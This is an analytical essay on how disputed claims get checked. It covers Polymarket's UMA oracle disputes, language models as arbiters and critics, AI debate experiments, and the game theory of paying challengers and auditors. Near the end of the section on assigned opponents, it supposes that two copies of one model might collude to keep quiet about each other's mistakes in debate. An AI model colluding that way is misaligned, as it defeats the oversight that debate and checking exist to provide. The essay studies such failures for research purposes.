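There is good evidence that the outcome was wrong, but weaker evidence that one account forced it. When *SoK* examined the distribution of votes later in 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6%, and it took around 13 wallets to pass 65%. If the distribution was similar in March, even one of the five largest holders needed many other votes. One person can own several wallets, so this doesn't rule out a single attacker. But *SoK* suggests that voters who see a whale backing a false answer may be afraid to vote for the true one, which would explain the outcome without a single attacker. The voter with 10,000 tokens is in this situation.

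It is also unclear whether anyone did it for money. The report on BornTooLate.eth found no sign that any participant made a large profit, though one was possible. Someone who bought 100,000 Yes shares at 9 cents would have paid $9,000 and collected $100,000. If the vote had gone the other way, the account would have lost about 650 of its 1.3 million tokens under the published penalty.

### Whether a jacket is a suit

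The voters in the mineral case could have looked up the right answer. Three months later, a larger dispute arose over evidence that everybody had already seen. Traders had bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers.

Traders who had bet on Yes argued that, under the market's rules, the outcome depended on how the media described the outfit, and that many outlets had called it a suit. DL News reports that the other side thought the jacket too stylised to count as a suit. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the first outcome was Yes, but after nine days and several disputes the final one was No. In May, UMA's voters had decided in a similar market that a similar outfit was not a suit.

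The two sides disagreed about the rules, so more photographs would not have helped. A vote is a defensible way to settle such a question because somebody has to choose an interpretation, and there is a case for following the decision from May. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

The trading is less reassuring. More than 57% of the market's $242 million volume came in the last six days, after the market should have closed. What Zelenskyy had worn was already fixed by then, so people seem to have been betting mostly on what the voters would do.

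Disputes over wording remain common. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the UMA tokens cast were for counting this as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. Wilhelm still thinks that it did not count under the rules. The vote could not be checked against an independent answer, so the large majority shows only that the voters agreed.

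### Voters who bet on the outcome

Wilhelm's case comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of May 2026, which Mint reprinted as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. The Journal linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes.

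XTB's *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, a Slovak summary of a similar analysis, reports that nine wallets cast about half the tokens voted in Polymarket disputes over three years, although more than 6,400 accounts took part. The nine almost always voted the same way and on the winning side. They may control the results, or they may read the evidence well and the evidence is usually clear. Their record isn't enough to tell which, because UMA defines the right answer as the one that wins the vote.

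UMA lets people vote on their own bets. One voter, who calls himself Scout, told the Journal that this improves decisions, because a voter with no money at stake spends at most five minutes on a dispute. He said the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He may be right about the effort, but a trader who has bet on Yes has a reason to look for arguments for Yes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money.

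The main rule change since the mineral case limits who can propose answers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract that Polymarket would manage, and UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025 (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). Polymarket can now restrict a market to proposers on an approved list. To join, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy of about 95%. Anyone can still dispute an answer, and the token holders still have the final say.

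UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August, when anyone could propose. The list of approved proposers began with 37 addresses and had 177 by November. Approved proposers might well have waited before answering the mineral question, so the change could have prevented that dispute, but it would not have affected the vote once the dispute had begun.

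By the time of the Journal's article, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes, more than in all of 2025, though trading had also grown quickly. UMA and Polymarket had considered improving or replacing the voting system, but XTB reports that Eigen Labs, which was due to help, had paused its work. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of finding the truth is open to manipulation.

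### AI models as arbiters

A language model has no bets on the outcome and can read the evidence for less than a cent, so several groups have tried using one to settle disputes. Wen and colleagues took the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final outcome and had five models with web access decide each one under Polymarket's rules. They ran each model three times per market and used its most frequent answer.

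In a second test, models saw only a market's rules and dates and had to predict whether it would be disputed. Half of the 1,098 markets had been disputed, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's outcome | Predicted disputes correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 57.0% |
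| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | not tested |

No model predicted disputes well. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught only about a third of the markets that were later disputed. Reversing all of GPT-4o's answers would have given 60%, the best score of the group. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from how events unfold, such as conflicting reports, and less from unclear rules. This is inconvenient for a dispute game, because it means nobody can set aside the difficult cases in advance by reading the questions.

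The much higher figure of 89.58% measures agreement with UMA, which can differ from accuracy. On a market like the mineral deal, a model that correctly answered No would be marked wrong. If UMA's voters were wrong in 5% of the 259 cases, the best model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6%, depending on how many of their mistakes it shared. In the suit case, it isn't clear what would count as a correct answer.

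The test may also have been easier than it looks. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search engine could still have returned a later article that gave the result. They also don't report how often a simple rule, such as always answering No, would have agreed with UMA. The finding is still useful for forecasting UMA's votes inexpensively.

Kota's experiment has better controls. It compared GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American betting exchange. All three models received the same packet of up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the outcome. Kalshi settles its own markets, so this experiment also measures agreement with an authority, though a different one. Answering No to every question would have scored 59%.

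The best single model was right on 82.42% of the questions. When the three models voted independently, with votes weighted by confidence, they reached 83.43%. Three models that were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would reach about 90% by majority vote. Kota's models gained only one percentage point because they tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between their errors. Adding more judges of the same kind would probably not help much.

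Disagreement between the models helped identify likely errors, though. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time, with about 12 mistakes in 559 questions. The overall accuracy of 83.43% implies that the vote was right only about 71% of the time on the rest. Kota suggests letting the models decide the questions they confidently agree on and sending the others to people.

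UMA has tested a model in the proposer's role, called the Optimistic Truth Bot. It first announced that the bot would publish recommended answers on the social network X while human proposers posted the official ones. UMA hoped to connect the bot to the oracle once its accuracy improved. In July 2025 the bot was still running alongside the human proposers with no money at risk, according to UMA (2025). One part of the bot sends each question to a specialised solver, and another audits the answer. Kota puts its accuracy at about 90% and its cost at half a cent per question.

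A bot with that accuracy would not meet the 95% standard for approved proposers if it answered every question, but it could choose which ones to answer. Kota also cites a test by Chainlink Labs, a company that supplies data to blockchains, in which a single-model oracle was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency.

A model with the final say has to be right, like a model that proposes answers, but it also has to resist people or other models that try to get a favourable verdict from it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues from experience with automated document review that such a model should advise, and that mechanical checks should be able to overrule it.

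### How well judges decide debates

UMA's voters and Kota's models examine the evidence directly, while a debate judge relies on two debaters to find what matters. Researchers have tested whether the debaters help.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate difficult questions about a text the judge had not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant" who could also quote the text but argued for a wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

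In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had made an error, such as overlooking a useful passage. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skilled experts should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% after a debate. The accuracy of a weaker language model acting as judge rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging for debate because training tends to make debaters more persuasive.

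These gains are partly due to the quotations, because a judge who knows nothing about a story learns something from any genuine passage, even without an argument around it. The rise from 60% to 88% therefore combines the benefit of seeing parts of the text with the benefit of hearing two sides. The 10-point gap in the 2023 experiment is a better measure of the benefit of hearing two sides, because the consultant could also quote the text.

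*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about a text hidden from the judge and on tasks without hidden text. The latter included mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the whole question and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Judges did better with debate than alone on the hidden-text questions, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

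A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can easily leave a judge worse off than no help would, so outperforming a consultant is only weak evidence that debate helps. The comparison with an unaided judge matters more to someone deciding whether to hold a debate, but the evidence on it for reasoning tasks is limited.

In the discussion part of Kota's experiment, the three models answered separately, then read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. Accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any of the three working alone. Kota found that confidently wrong models had led others to abandon correct answers. All three had the same sources, so none could win the argument by producing a quotation the others hadn't seen.

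Kota's setup differs somewhat from AI safety via debate. The models had no assigned sides and no separate judge, and nobody had trained them to find flaws in each other's arguments. They were also much weaker than the strongest models available in 2026. But a debate judge has to resist confident wrong arguments, and Kota's models did this badly.

### Who could settle the dispute over the audit report

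Suppose the challenger says the program pays out before it updates the customer's balance, and the operator says the check on line 1,190 makes this harmless. The company has to choose a referee.

Token voters would have 24 hours to commit their votes, but by the earlier estimate a person would need 333 hours to check the written argument for the whole program. Most voters would probably guess how the others would vote, and if the report came from a well-regarded model, the obvious guess would be that the program is safe. A challenger who was right about an obscure flaw could easily lose the bond. "Unknown" might be the honest answer, but it would do little to help a company decide whether to release the program.

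The voters would be more useful if both sides agreed on what the program does but disagreed about whether it counts as "exploitable", for example because only an employee with special access could make the double withdrawal. Like the question about the suit, this one is about what words mean, and the company mainly needs an answer that it can predict and that nobody with a bet on the outcome controls. A written definition in the original request would meet that need better than a vote.

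A small committee of security specialists could read the disputed lines properly and explain its decision, and its members would have reputations to lose. But the company would have to trust whoever chose them and pay them for every dispute, which removes much of the appeal of an open system. Kalshi has a somewhat similar arrangement. Its staff settle markets from sources named in advance, and a review committee handles ambiguous cases.

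AI arbiters would be far cheaper. The company could use several and call in a specialist whenever they disagreed. Their agreement would be less reassuring here than on Kalshi's questions, where the models could read news reports of the result. If the arbiters resemble the model that wrote the report, they may all miss the same bug.

A debate would show the judge the fifteen lines that matter, which resembles the experiments with hidden text, where debate worked well. The judge would then have to work out whether a second request can arrive between the payment and the update. That is closer to the reasoning tasks, where debate had mixed results. Even if the judge matched the 84% accuracy of the 2023 human judges, the side that was right would lose its bond in about one dispute in six.

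The company can rely less on any of these judges by changing what counts as proof. It could state in its request that a working script always defeats a clean report, and give challengers a copy of the program to attack. The referee would then need to use judgement only when a challenger could explain a flaw but not demonstrate it.

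## Paying someone to check

Challengers will attack the program or rerun the model only if they expect the work to pay. A reward for proving fraud may not be enough. If operators rarely cheat, a challenger who checks every report will almost never collect the reward, so it saves money by not checking. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, compares this to policing: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." But if nobody checks, operators can cheat safely, a problem researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

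Bitcoin's miners, the computers that add new entries to its blockchain, are supposed to check each other's entries for free. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a July 2015 split that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

### How often anyone checks

Economists call this an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. Suppose an operator who posts a false report gains G = $100 if nobody checks it and forfeits a bond of S = $900 if somebody does. A check costs the challenger C = $10, and proving fraud earns them R = $1,000. For now, assume that a check always exposes a false report and that the referee is always right.

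| | Operator is honest | Operator cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger checks | Challenger −$10, operator $0 | Challenger +$990, operator −$900 |
| Challenger doesn't check | Both $0 | Challenger $0, operator +$100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the challenger always checks, the operator is better off being honest, and checking wastes money. If the challenger then stops, the operator is better off cheating, and checking becomes profitable again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

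If the challenger checks with probability q, cheating earns the operator (1 − q)G − qS on average. Honesty earns nothing extra, so the operator is indifferent when this is zero:

q = G/(G + S) = 100/(100 + 900) = 10%.

If the operator cheats with probability p, a check earns the challenger pR − C on average, which is zero when

p = C/R = 10/1,000 = 1%.

About ten out of 1,000 reports are false, and nine of those go unchallenged. The challenger spends $1,000 on 100 checks and earns one $1,000 reward, so it only breaks even.

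If the reward R rises to $10,000, the operator cheats only 0.1% of the time, but the challenger still checks 10% of reports, because the checking rate q depends only on what the operator stands to gain and lose. If the bond S rises to $9,900 instead, the challenger checks only 1% of reports and the operator still cheats 1% of the time, so slightly more false reports get through. A larger bond reduces cheating only if the reward grows with it.

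The reward can't safely exceed the bond, though. In this example, an operator could post a false report, challenge it under another name and make $100. Systems therefore usually pay the challenger only part of what the loser forfeits. The original design in *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) gave the winner half of the loser's deposit. With a reward of $450, half the $900 bond, the operator would cheat 2.2% of the time.

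In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) apply the inspection game to rollups. They add a loss, L, that the checker suffers if a false claim gets through, which lowers the rate of cheating to C/(R + L). In their example, a check costs $1, the rollup holds $1 billion, the proposer has deposited $1 million and the checker has deposited $100,000. The checker examines 99.9% of claims, the proposer cheats about once in 1.1 million claims, and a false claim gets through about once in a billion. They expect real systems to do better, because some people check out of altruism or to protect their reputation.

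That is very safe, but only because the proposer's deposit is a million times the cost of a check. If rerunning an AI model cost $10, the operator would have to deposit $10 million to match that ratio.

Adding more checkers makes the result worse. With 12 checkers instead of one, each examines only 44% of claims because they expect to share any reward. The chance that at least one of them checks a given claim is still 99.9%, but false claims become nearly six times as common. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline. In the "AnyTrust" calculation in *OPML*, by contrast, every additional validator makes the system safer. *OPML* also acknowledges the dilemma, and notes that a rational validator will never check if the proposer cheats rarely enough.

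The company has a large L because a missed bug could lose its customers' money. This gives it the best reason to check, but it can't rerun the model or confidently read the code.

### When a suspicion is worth acting on

After rerunning a computation, a challenger knows whether the execution claim is false. Someone who has read the program and suspects that the report missed a bug is less certain. Let b be this challenger's belief that the report is bad, and B the bond it forfeits if it loses the dispute. The cost of checking is already spent, so a dispute earns bR − (1 − b)B on average. This is positive only if

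b > B/(B + R).

With R = $1,000 and B = $500, the threshold is one third. A challenger who sees a 20% chance of a serious bug will stay silent, even though the company would want to know about that risk. Under the rules Kalodner and colleagues proposed, the threshold is two thirds if both sides deposit the same amount, because the winner gains only half of the loser's deposit.

Lowering the bond would encourage people to challenge on weaker suspicions, but it would also attract people who haven't checked. If 1% of reports are false, a challenger can profit by disputing reports at random whenever B is below about $10. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) finds a similar effect, in which validators with little or no stake prefer challenging at random to paying for a real check. Landis doesn't rule out random challenges as part of a solution, but they would create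 many pointless disputes.

The threshold also assumes that the judge is always right. Suppose the judge is right only 84% of the time, like the human judges in the 2023 debate experiment. With B = $100, a challenger with no case would earn 0.16 × $1,000 − 0.84 × $100 = $76 on average. With B = $9,000, even a challenger who was certain of a bug would lose $600 on average. Only a bond between about $190 and $5,250 would avoid both problems, and a less accurate judge would narrow that range.

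### Planting errors for checkers to find

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment rule can make it stable for everybody to be honest all the time if checking costs anything, checkers can report only "success" or "fail", and honest work always passes. As cheating disappears, checkers can no longer expect to earn anything from a reward for catching it.

Truebit addresses this by ensuring that there are errors to find. The proposer has to post a wrong answer, called a forced error, in about one task in 1,000, and anyone who challenges it wins or shares a jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected paying for every check because a checker could take the money without checking.

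The proposer commits to a right answer and a wrong one before it knows which it will post. The choice depends on the hash of the next block of Ethereum transactions and a secret random number that the proposer committed to earlier. If the wrong answer is chosen, checkers can't distinguish this forced error from an ordinary answer without doing the computation. If someone challenges it, the proposer reveals the secret number and the right answer, so the customer still gets a correct result.

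If each check costs $10 and the only errors are forced ones, the jackpot must be at least $10,000 for a single checker to break even. Truebit never pays out more than a third of its fund at once, so the fund would need $30,000. Customers pay for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. If the tax supports six checkers per task and an attacker controls at most a sixth of the checkers' deposits, they calculate that honest checkers will examine any given answer more than 99% of the time.

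The jackpots create new ways to cheat. For example, a proposer could publish its secret number early to show that its answer isn't a forced error. Checkers would lose interest, so the proposer could get a false answer accepted. To prevent this, Truebit confiscates the proposer's deposit, gives half of it to whoever reports the leak, and assigns the task again.

Fake identities are harder to deal with. Truebit cuts the payout sharply as the number of challengers grows, so that posing as several checkers earns nothing extra. Kalodner and colleagues show that this can fail when the game is repeated. Suppose a check costs $10 and, when there are m apparent checkers, each expects to earn $45/2ᵐ per task. Two real checkers would earn $11.25 each, for a profit of $1.25. One checker posing as two would collect $22.50, for a profit of $12.50. A newcomer would be the third apparent checker and earn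 $5.63, less than the cost of a check, so it stays away. Customers who think they have two independent checkers are then relying on one, who may be dishonest.

Mamageishvili and Felten propose an attention test that doesn't require false answers. For each claim, some checkers must post a short message, and a checker can find out whether it is one of them only by computing the result. A checker that fails to post a required message loses its deposit. Suppose checking a claim costs $10, posting a message costs $1, a correct message earns $100, and the deposit is $900. Testing each checker just over 1% of the time would make checking better than guessing, but checkers would need a test about 10% of the time to cover their costs. At that rate, every checker examines every claim, and the system pays each of them about $10 per claim.

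One checker could still compute the result and sell it to the rest. Attention tests also need a result that every honest checker computes identically, which exists for an execution claim but not for the claim that a program is safe. The company could instead hide known bugs in copies of its program, as a kind of forced error, but this would reward people for finding the kinds of bugs the company already knows how to write.

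### Random audits

A system can also order checks itself. In the original example, auditing more than 10% of reports would make cheating unprofitable. The dilemma arises because volunteers stop looking when there is nothing to find, but the system can commit to a fixed audit rate and keep checking even if every report is honest.

TAO combines random audits, which users fund through their fees, with voluntary challenges. Yao and colleagues calculate the penalty needed to stop a proposer from swapping in a cheaper model. If the proposer is caught with probability d, and honest proposers are wrongly penalised with probability f, the penalty must exceed

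saving from cheating/(d − f).

At a 5% detection rate with no false positives, the penalty must be more than 20 times the saving to deter cheating. If an honest run costs $10 and the cheaper model costs $2, the saving is $8, so the penalty must be more than $160. Wrongly penalising 1% of honest proposers raises that threshold to $200, and wrongly penalising 4% raises it to $800. At 5%, no penalty works, because honest proposers are penalised as often as cheats.

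This calculation covers only the money saved on computation. Yao and colleagues dismiss subtler attacks because finding one would cost far more than the proposer's fee. But a thief who wants the company to release a faulty program could gain thousands of times that fee, so the penalty would have to rise accordingly.

Yao and colleagues also set the reward for a successful challenge above its cost. But a challenger has to pay for the check before knowing whether the output is bad, and profits only if it is. If one output in 100 is bad, the reward must be at least 100 times the cost for checking to break even. The random audits therefore matter most when cheating is rare.

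The auditors can be lazy too. A committee member who votes "clean" without rerunning anything avoids the work of checking, still collects the fee, and will almost always be right.

### Paying checkers to match each other

Peer prediction pays checkers according to how their reports compare with each other's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because every checker could report "clean" and still be paid. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with flags, which are marks that the system hides in the work.

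In their example, a quarter of the pieces of work contain flag 1 and another quarter contain flag 2. Each checker has a 50% chance of finding a flag that is there. A checker who finds flag 1 knows there is a 50% chance that the other checker found it too. For someone who hasn't looked, the chance is only 12.5%. A payment rule can exploit this gap. These invented payments would work if fraud were negligible:

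| A checker reports | If the other report matches | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flag | +$60 | −$20 |
| Nothing | +$36 | −$120 |

If the other checker is honest, a checker who reports truthfully earns an average of $20 after finding a flag and $10 after finding nothing, which covers the $10 cost of looking. A checker who doesn't look loses an average of $3 by reporting nothing or $10 by guessing a flag. A complete scheme would also need payments for reporting real fraud. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for two checkers under fairly mild conditions, as long as fraud is rare enough.

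However, their proof assumes that the other checker is honest. Under these payments, both honest checking and not checking at all are stable. If both checkers agree always to report flag 1, each earns $60 without doing any work. Even without an agreement, if one checker gets lazy and always reports nothing, the other does best by doing the same and collecting $36.

A company that hid the flags itself could avoid this by comparing each report with its own list. Zhao and colleagues wanted a system that works without a trusted party to mark the answers, which is much harder.

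### Bribes and delays

A cheater can also use the reward to estimate how large a bribe to offer. If a single challenger expects $1,000 for exposing a false report, the operator can offer it slightly more to keep quiet, which is worthwhile if the fraud earns enough. Bribery is less reliable with several challengers, because one of them could take the money and then challenge under another name.

A corrupt challenger could also start a dispute and lose on purpose, so that the false claim appears to have survived a challenge. Kalodner and colleagues prevented this by discarding every disputed claim, even if its proposer won. The proposer could then post the claim again and face new challengers.

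The briber might instead pay the people who run the blockchain to leave out honest challenges, an attack that Berger, Felten and colleagues study in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. A longer challenge window should make this more expensive, because the briber has to keep the challenges out for longer. But it doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma, because it gives challengers no more reason to check.

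Some attackers only want to cause a delay. Offchain Labs' *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* describes them as trying to stop any result from being confirmed, rather than to get a false one confirmed. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of someone who will lose 1,000 ether if a correct answer arrives in time. If the proposer's deposit is only 10 ether, this person can profit by becoming the proposer and posting a deliberately wrong answer.

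Fake identities make delays worse, because early dispute protocols required an honest party to defeat each opponent separately. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* explains that such a protocol exposes individual liars rather than the lie itself. *Delay Attacks on Rollups* describes a solution from contributors to Cartesi, another rollup project, in which the honest side's deposit needs to grow only with the logarithm of the attackers' funds.

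### An opponent who is always paid

The assigned opponent in a debate does not face the verifier's dilemma, because the developer rewards it for winning and pays for its computation whether or not there is a mistake to find.

The table compares the costs for 1,000 outputs at the original price of $10 per check. It assumes that paid checkers do their job, that a check always finds a fault if there is one, and that operators care only about money.

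| Arrangement | Outputs checked | Cost of checking | False outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary challengers | 100 | $1,000 | 9 |
| Random audits of just over 10% | About 100 | About $1,000 | 0 |
| Forced errors, one checker per output | 1,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| Assigned opponent | 1,000 | $10,000 | 0 |

Random audits work by deterrence, so although they look like the best value, they don't prevent honest mistakes. An operator who might lose $900 will stop inventing reports, but no penalty can make its model notice the bug at line 1,204. Auditing 10% of reports also leaves the other 90% unexamined, while an assigned opponent at least looks at every report.

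*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar arrangement for execution claims. As in refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two provers. If their answers and commitments match, both receive a modest payment. If they differ, the client runs a short search, as in other dispute games, and pays the winner a much larger amount and the loser nothing.

Suppose a matching answer pays $15, winning a dispute pays $100, and the computation costs $10. The provers could both submit the same made-up answer and earn $15 each without doing any work. But a prover who secretly ran the computation would then win the dispute and make $90. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest computation is the only equilibrium, even if the provers can talk to each other. The proof fails if they can make binding deals. A contract requiring whoever breaks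 the deal to pay the other prover $100 would turn the $90 profit into a $10 loss.

Two copies of one model might collude without a contract. If they reason the same way, each may expect the other to keep quiet about mistakes whenever it does so itself. The reward for winning a debate discourages this, because a debater who ignores its opponent's mistake gives up a likely win. But two equally good debaters each win about half of their debates whether they compete honestly or take turns losing, so colluding doesn't lower their average reward. A copy that broke the arrangement would win more often, but training can reinforce that behaviour only if a copy tries it.

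## How often AI critics notice errors

A challenger who gets paid for every check may still miss an error. A challenger's recognition rate is the probability that, when it checks a bad output, it notices that the output is bad.

A critic that objects to everything has a recognition rate of 100%, so researchers also measure the false alarm rate, the share of good outputs that a critic wrongly rejects. OpenAI trained models to write critiques for human evaluators in 2022 and 2024. More recent models are far more capable, but their results vary greatly by task.

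### Finding bugs in short programs

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer hardware. Each of the 114 designs had a written specification, a correct version and a buggy version, and a simulator had confirmed which was which. The models saw one version at a time and said whether it met the specification. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False alarms varied much more, from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

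These conditions suit a critic very well. The specification states what the design should do, and 97 of the 114 bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model family that is probably weaker than most of the reviewers. On 42 designs, Mahmud also compared the models' natural bugs with planted ones, which were single deliberate changes such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so experiments with planted errors may overstate recognition rates.

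A critic can also be right that a design is buggy but wrong about why. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%. In a dispute, an objection that names the wrong defect would probably lose.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI critic a much harder task. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions that passed every visible test, but 110 of them failed hidden tests. The critic, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the specification, the visible tests and the function. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but also rejected 16.0% of the correct functions.

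Dong was testing his own auditing system, so he had little reason to make it look bad. The low detection rates partly reflect vague specifications. Three families of critics all missed the same 57 defective functions, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these did something the specification had left open. The company's order is vague in the same way if it doesn't define "exploitable".

The rates also depend on how serious a problem must be to count. When a stronger model from Anthropic reviewed the same functions eight times, it flagged a problem as serious enough to block release in about 4% of the defective functions and 3% of the correct ones. It mentioned a problem of any severity in 59% of the defective functions and 34% of the correct ones.

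Dong also compared a model with a mechanical check that traced each number in a report of scientific results to its source file. The mechanical check caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in every file. The model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. The mechanical check resembles a check of the execution claim, while catching the consistent errors required a critic that could judge whether the result made sense.

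### Finding errors in proofs and papers

In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 200 proofs of competition problems step by step. Three leading models of the time had written the proofs. GPT-5, acting as critic, rejected 94% of the flawed proofs and 14% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 20% of the flawed proofs and 2% of the correct ones.

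GPT-4.1 was therefore far too lenient with proofs but far too strict with hardware designs, rejecting 59% of the correct ones. A critic's rates on one task may not hold on another.

Locating an error, as a debate or dispute game requires, was harder than noticing that one existed. GPT-5 identified the first wrong step in 63% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 3.3 70B in about 1%.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two ways critics go wrong. Sometimes a critic repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, and sometimes it fills in a missing argument itself and credits the proof with it. A reviewer who knows how a payment program should work could easily make the second mistake.

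AI critics notice a smaller share of errors in scientific papers. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a test with 713 planted errors, each of which undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model, found 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83.2% of the 316 problems it reported in real papers. The two tests used different kinds of error, so the gap doesn't show that one system is better.

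In the earlier example, about 7% of the clean security reports were wrong. The last column below shows what share of a critic's objections to such reports would be right if the critic performed as it did in each experiment.

| Critic and task | Flawed work caught | Good work rejected | Objections that would be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking, hardware designs | 97% | 2% | 80% |
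| GPT-4.1, hardware designs | 98% | 59% | 11% |
| GPT-5, proofs | 94% | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1, proofs | 20% | 2% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Python functions, eight readings | 30% | 16% | 12% |

A challenger who can win $1,000 or lose a $500 bond needs at least a one in three chance of being right to break even. Only the first critic is right much more often than that while also catching most of the flaws. GPT-4.1 is also right often enough when it objects to proofs, but it would miss four out of five bad reports.

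### What false alarms do to human reviewers

A critic can save a human reviewer time. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a model's explanations cut the average time to check an automated bug warning from about 10 minutes to 3. The time saved doesn't show that reviewers made better decisions, since someone who believes a wrong explanation also finishes sooner.

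When anyone can submit objections, false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed their bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Requiring a bond is one way to discourage careless reports.

Another option is to have a second model filter out the false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested this on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Two tools that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision dismissed 14 and 18 of the real bugs. A third tool had the model write a small test setup for each warning and left the decision to a conventional analysis program. It dismissed none of the real bugs and removed 102 of the false alarms. This supports using a model to prepare evidence and, where possible, a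 program to judge it.

### Whether more critics help

Suppose each of ten critics notices a flaw with probability 0.2. If they do so independently, at least one notices it 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, that figure stays at 20%, the same as for a single critic.

Real critics probably fall somewhere between missing flaws independently and all missing the same ones. Suppose half of the flaws are invisible to every critic, and each critic independently catches 40% of the other half. One critic catches 20% of all flaws on average, and ten together catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%. Adding more critics cannot raise the rate above 50%. More critics also cause more false alarms. If each of ten independent critics rejects 5% of good outputs, about 40% of good outputs will get at least one rejection.

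Dong's eight readings caught about 30% of the defects, but would have caught about 60% if they had been independent. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the total to 48%, but together those critics also rejected 36% of the correct functions. After 40 readings from six families, 32 of the 110 defective functions remained undetected.

A majority vote among repeated readings by one model helps even less. When Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on each design, all five agreed 93–94% of the time, and voting did not improve accuracy. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes from up to 16 quick readings by a small model and found almost no gain, but letting the same model reason longer helped a lot.

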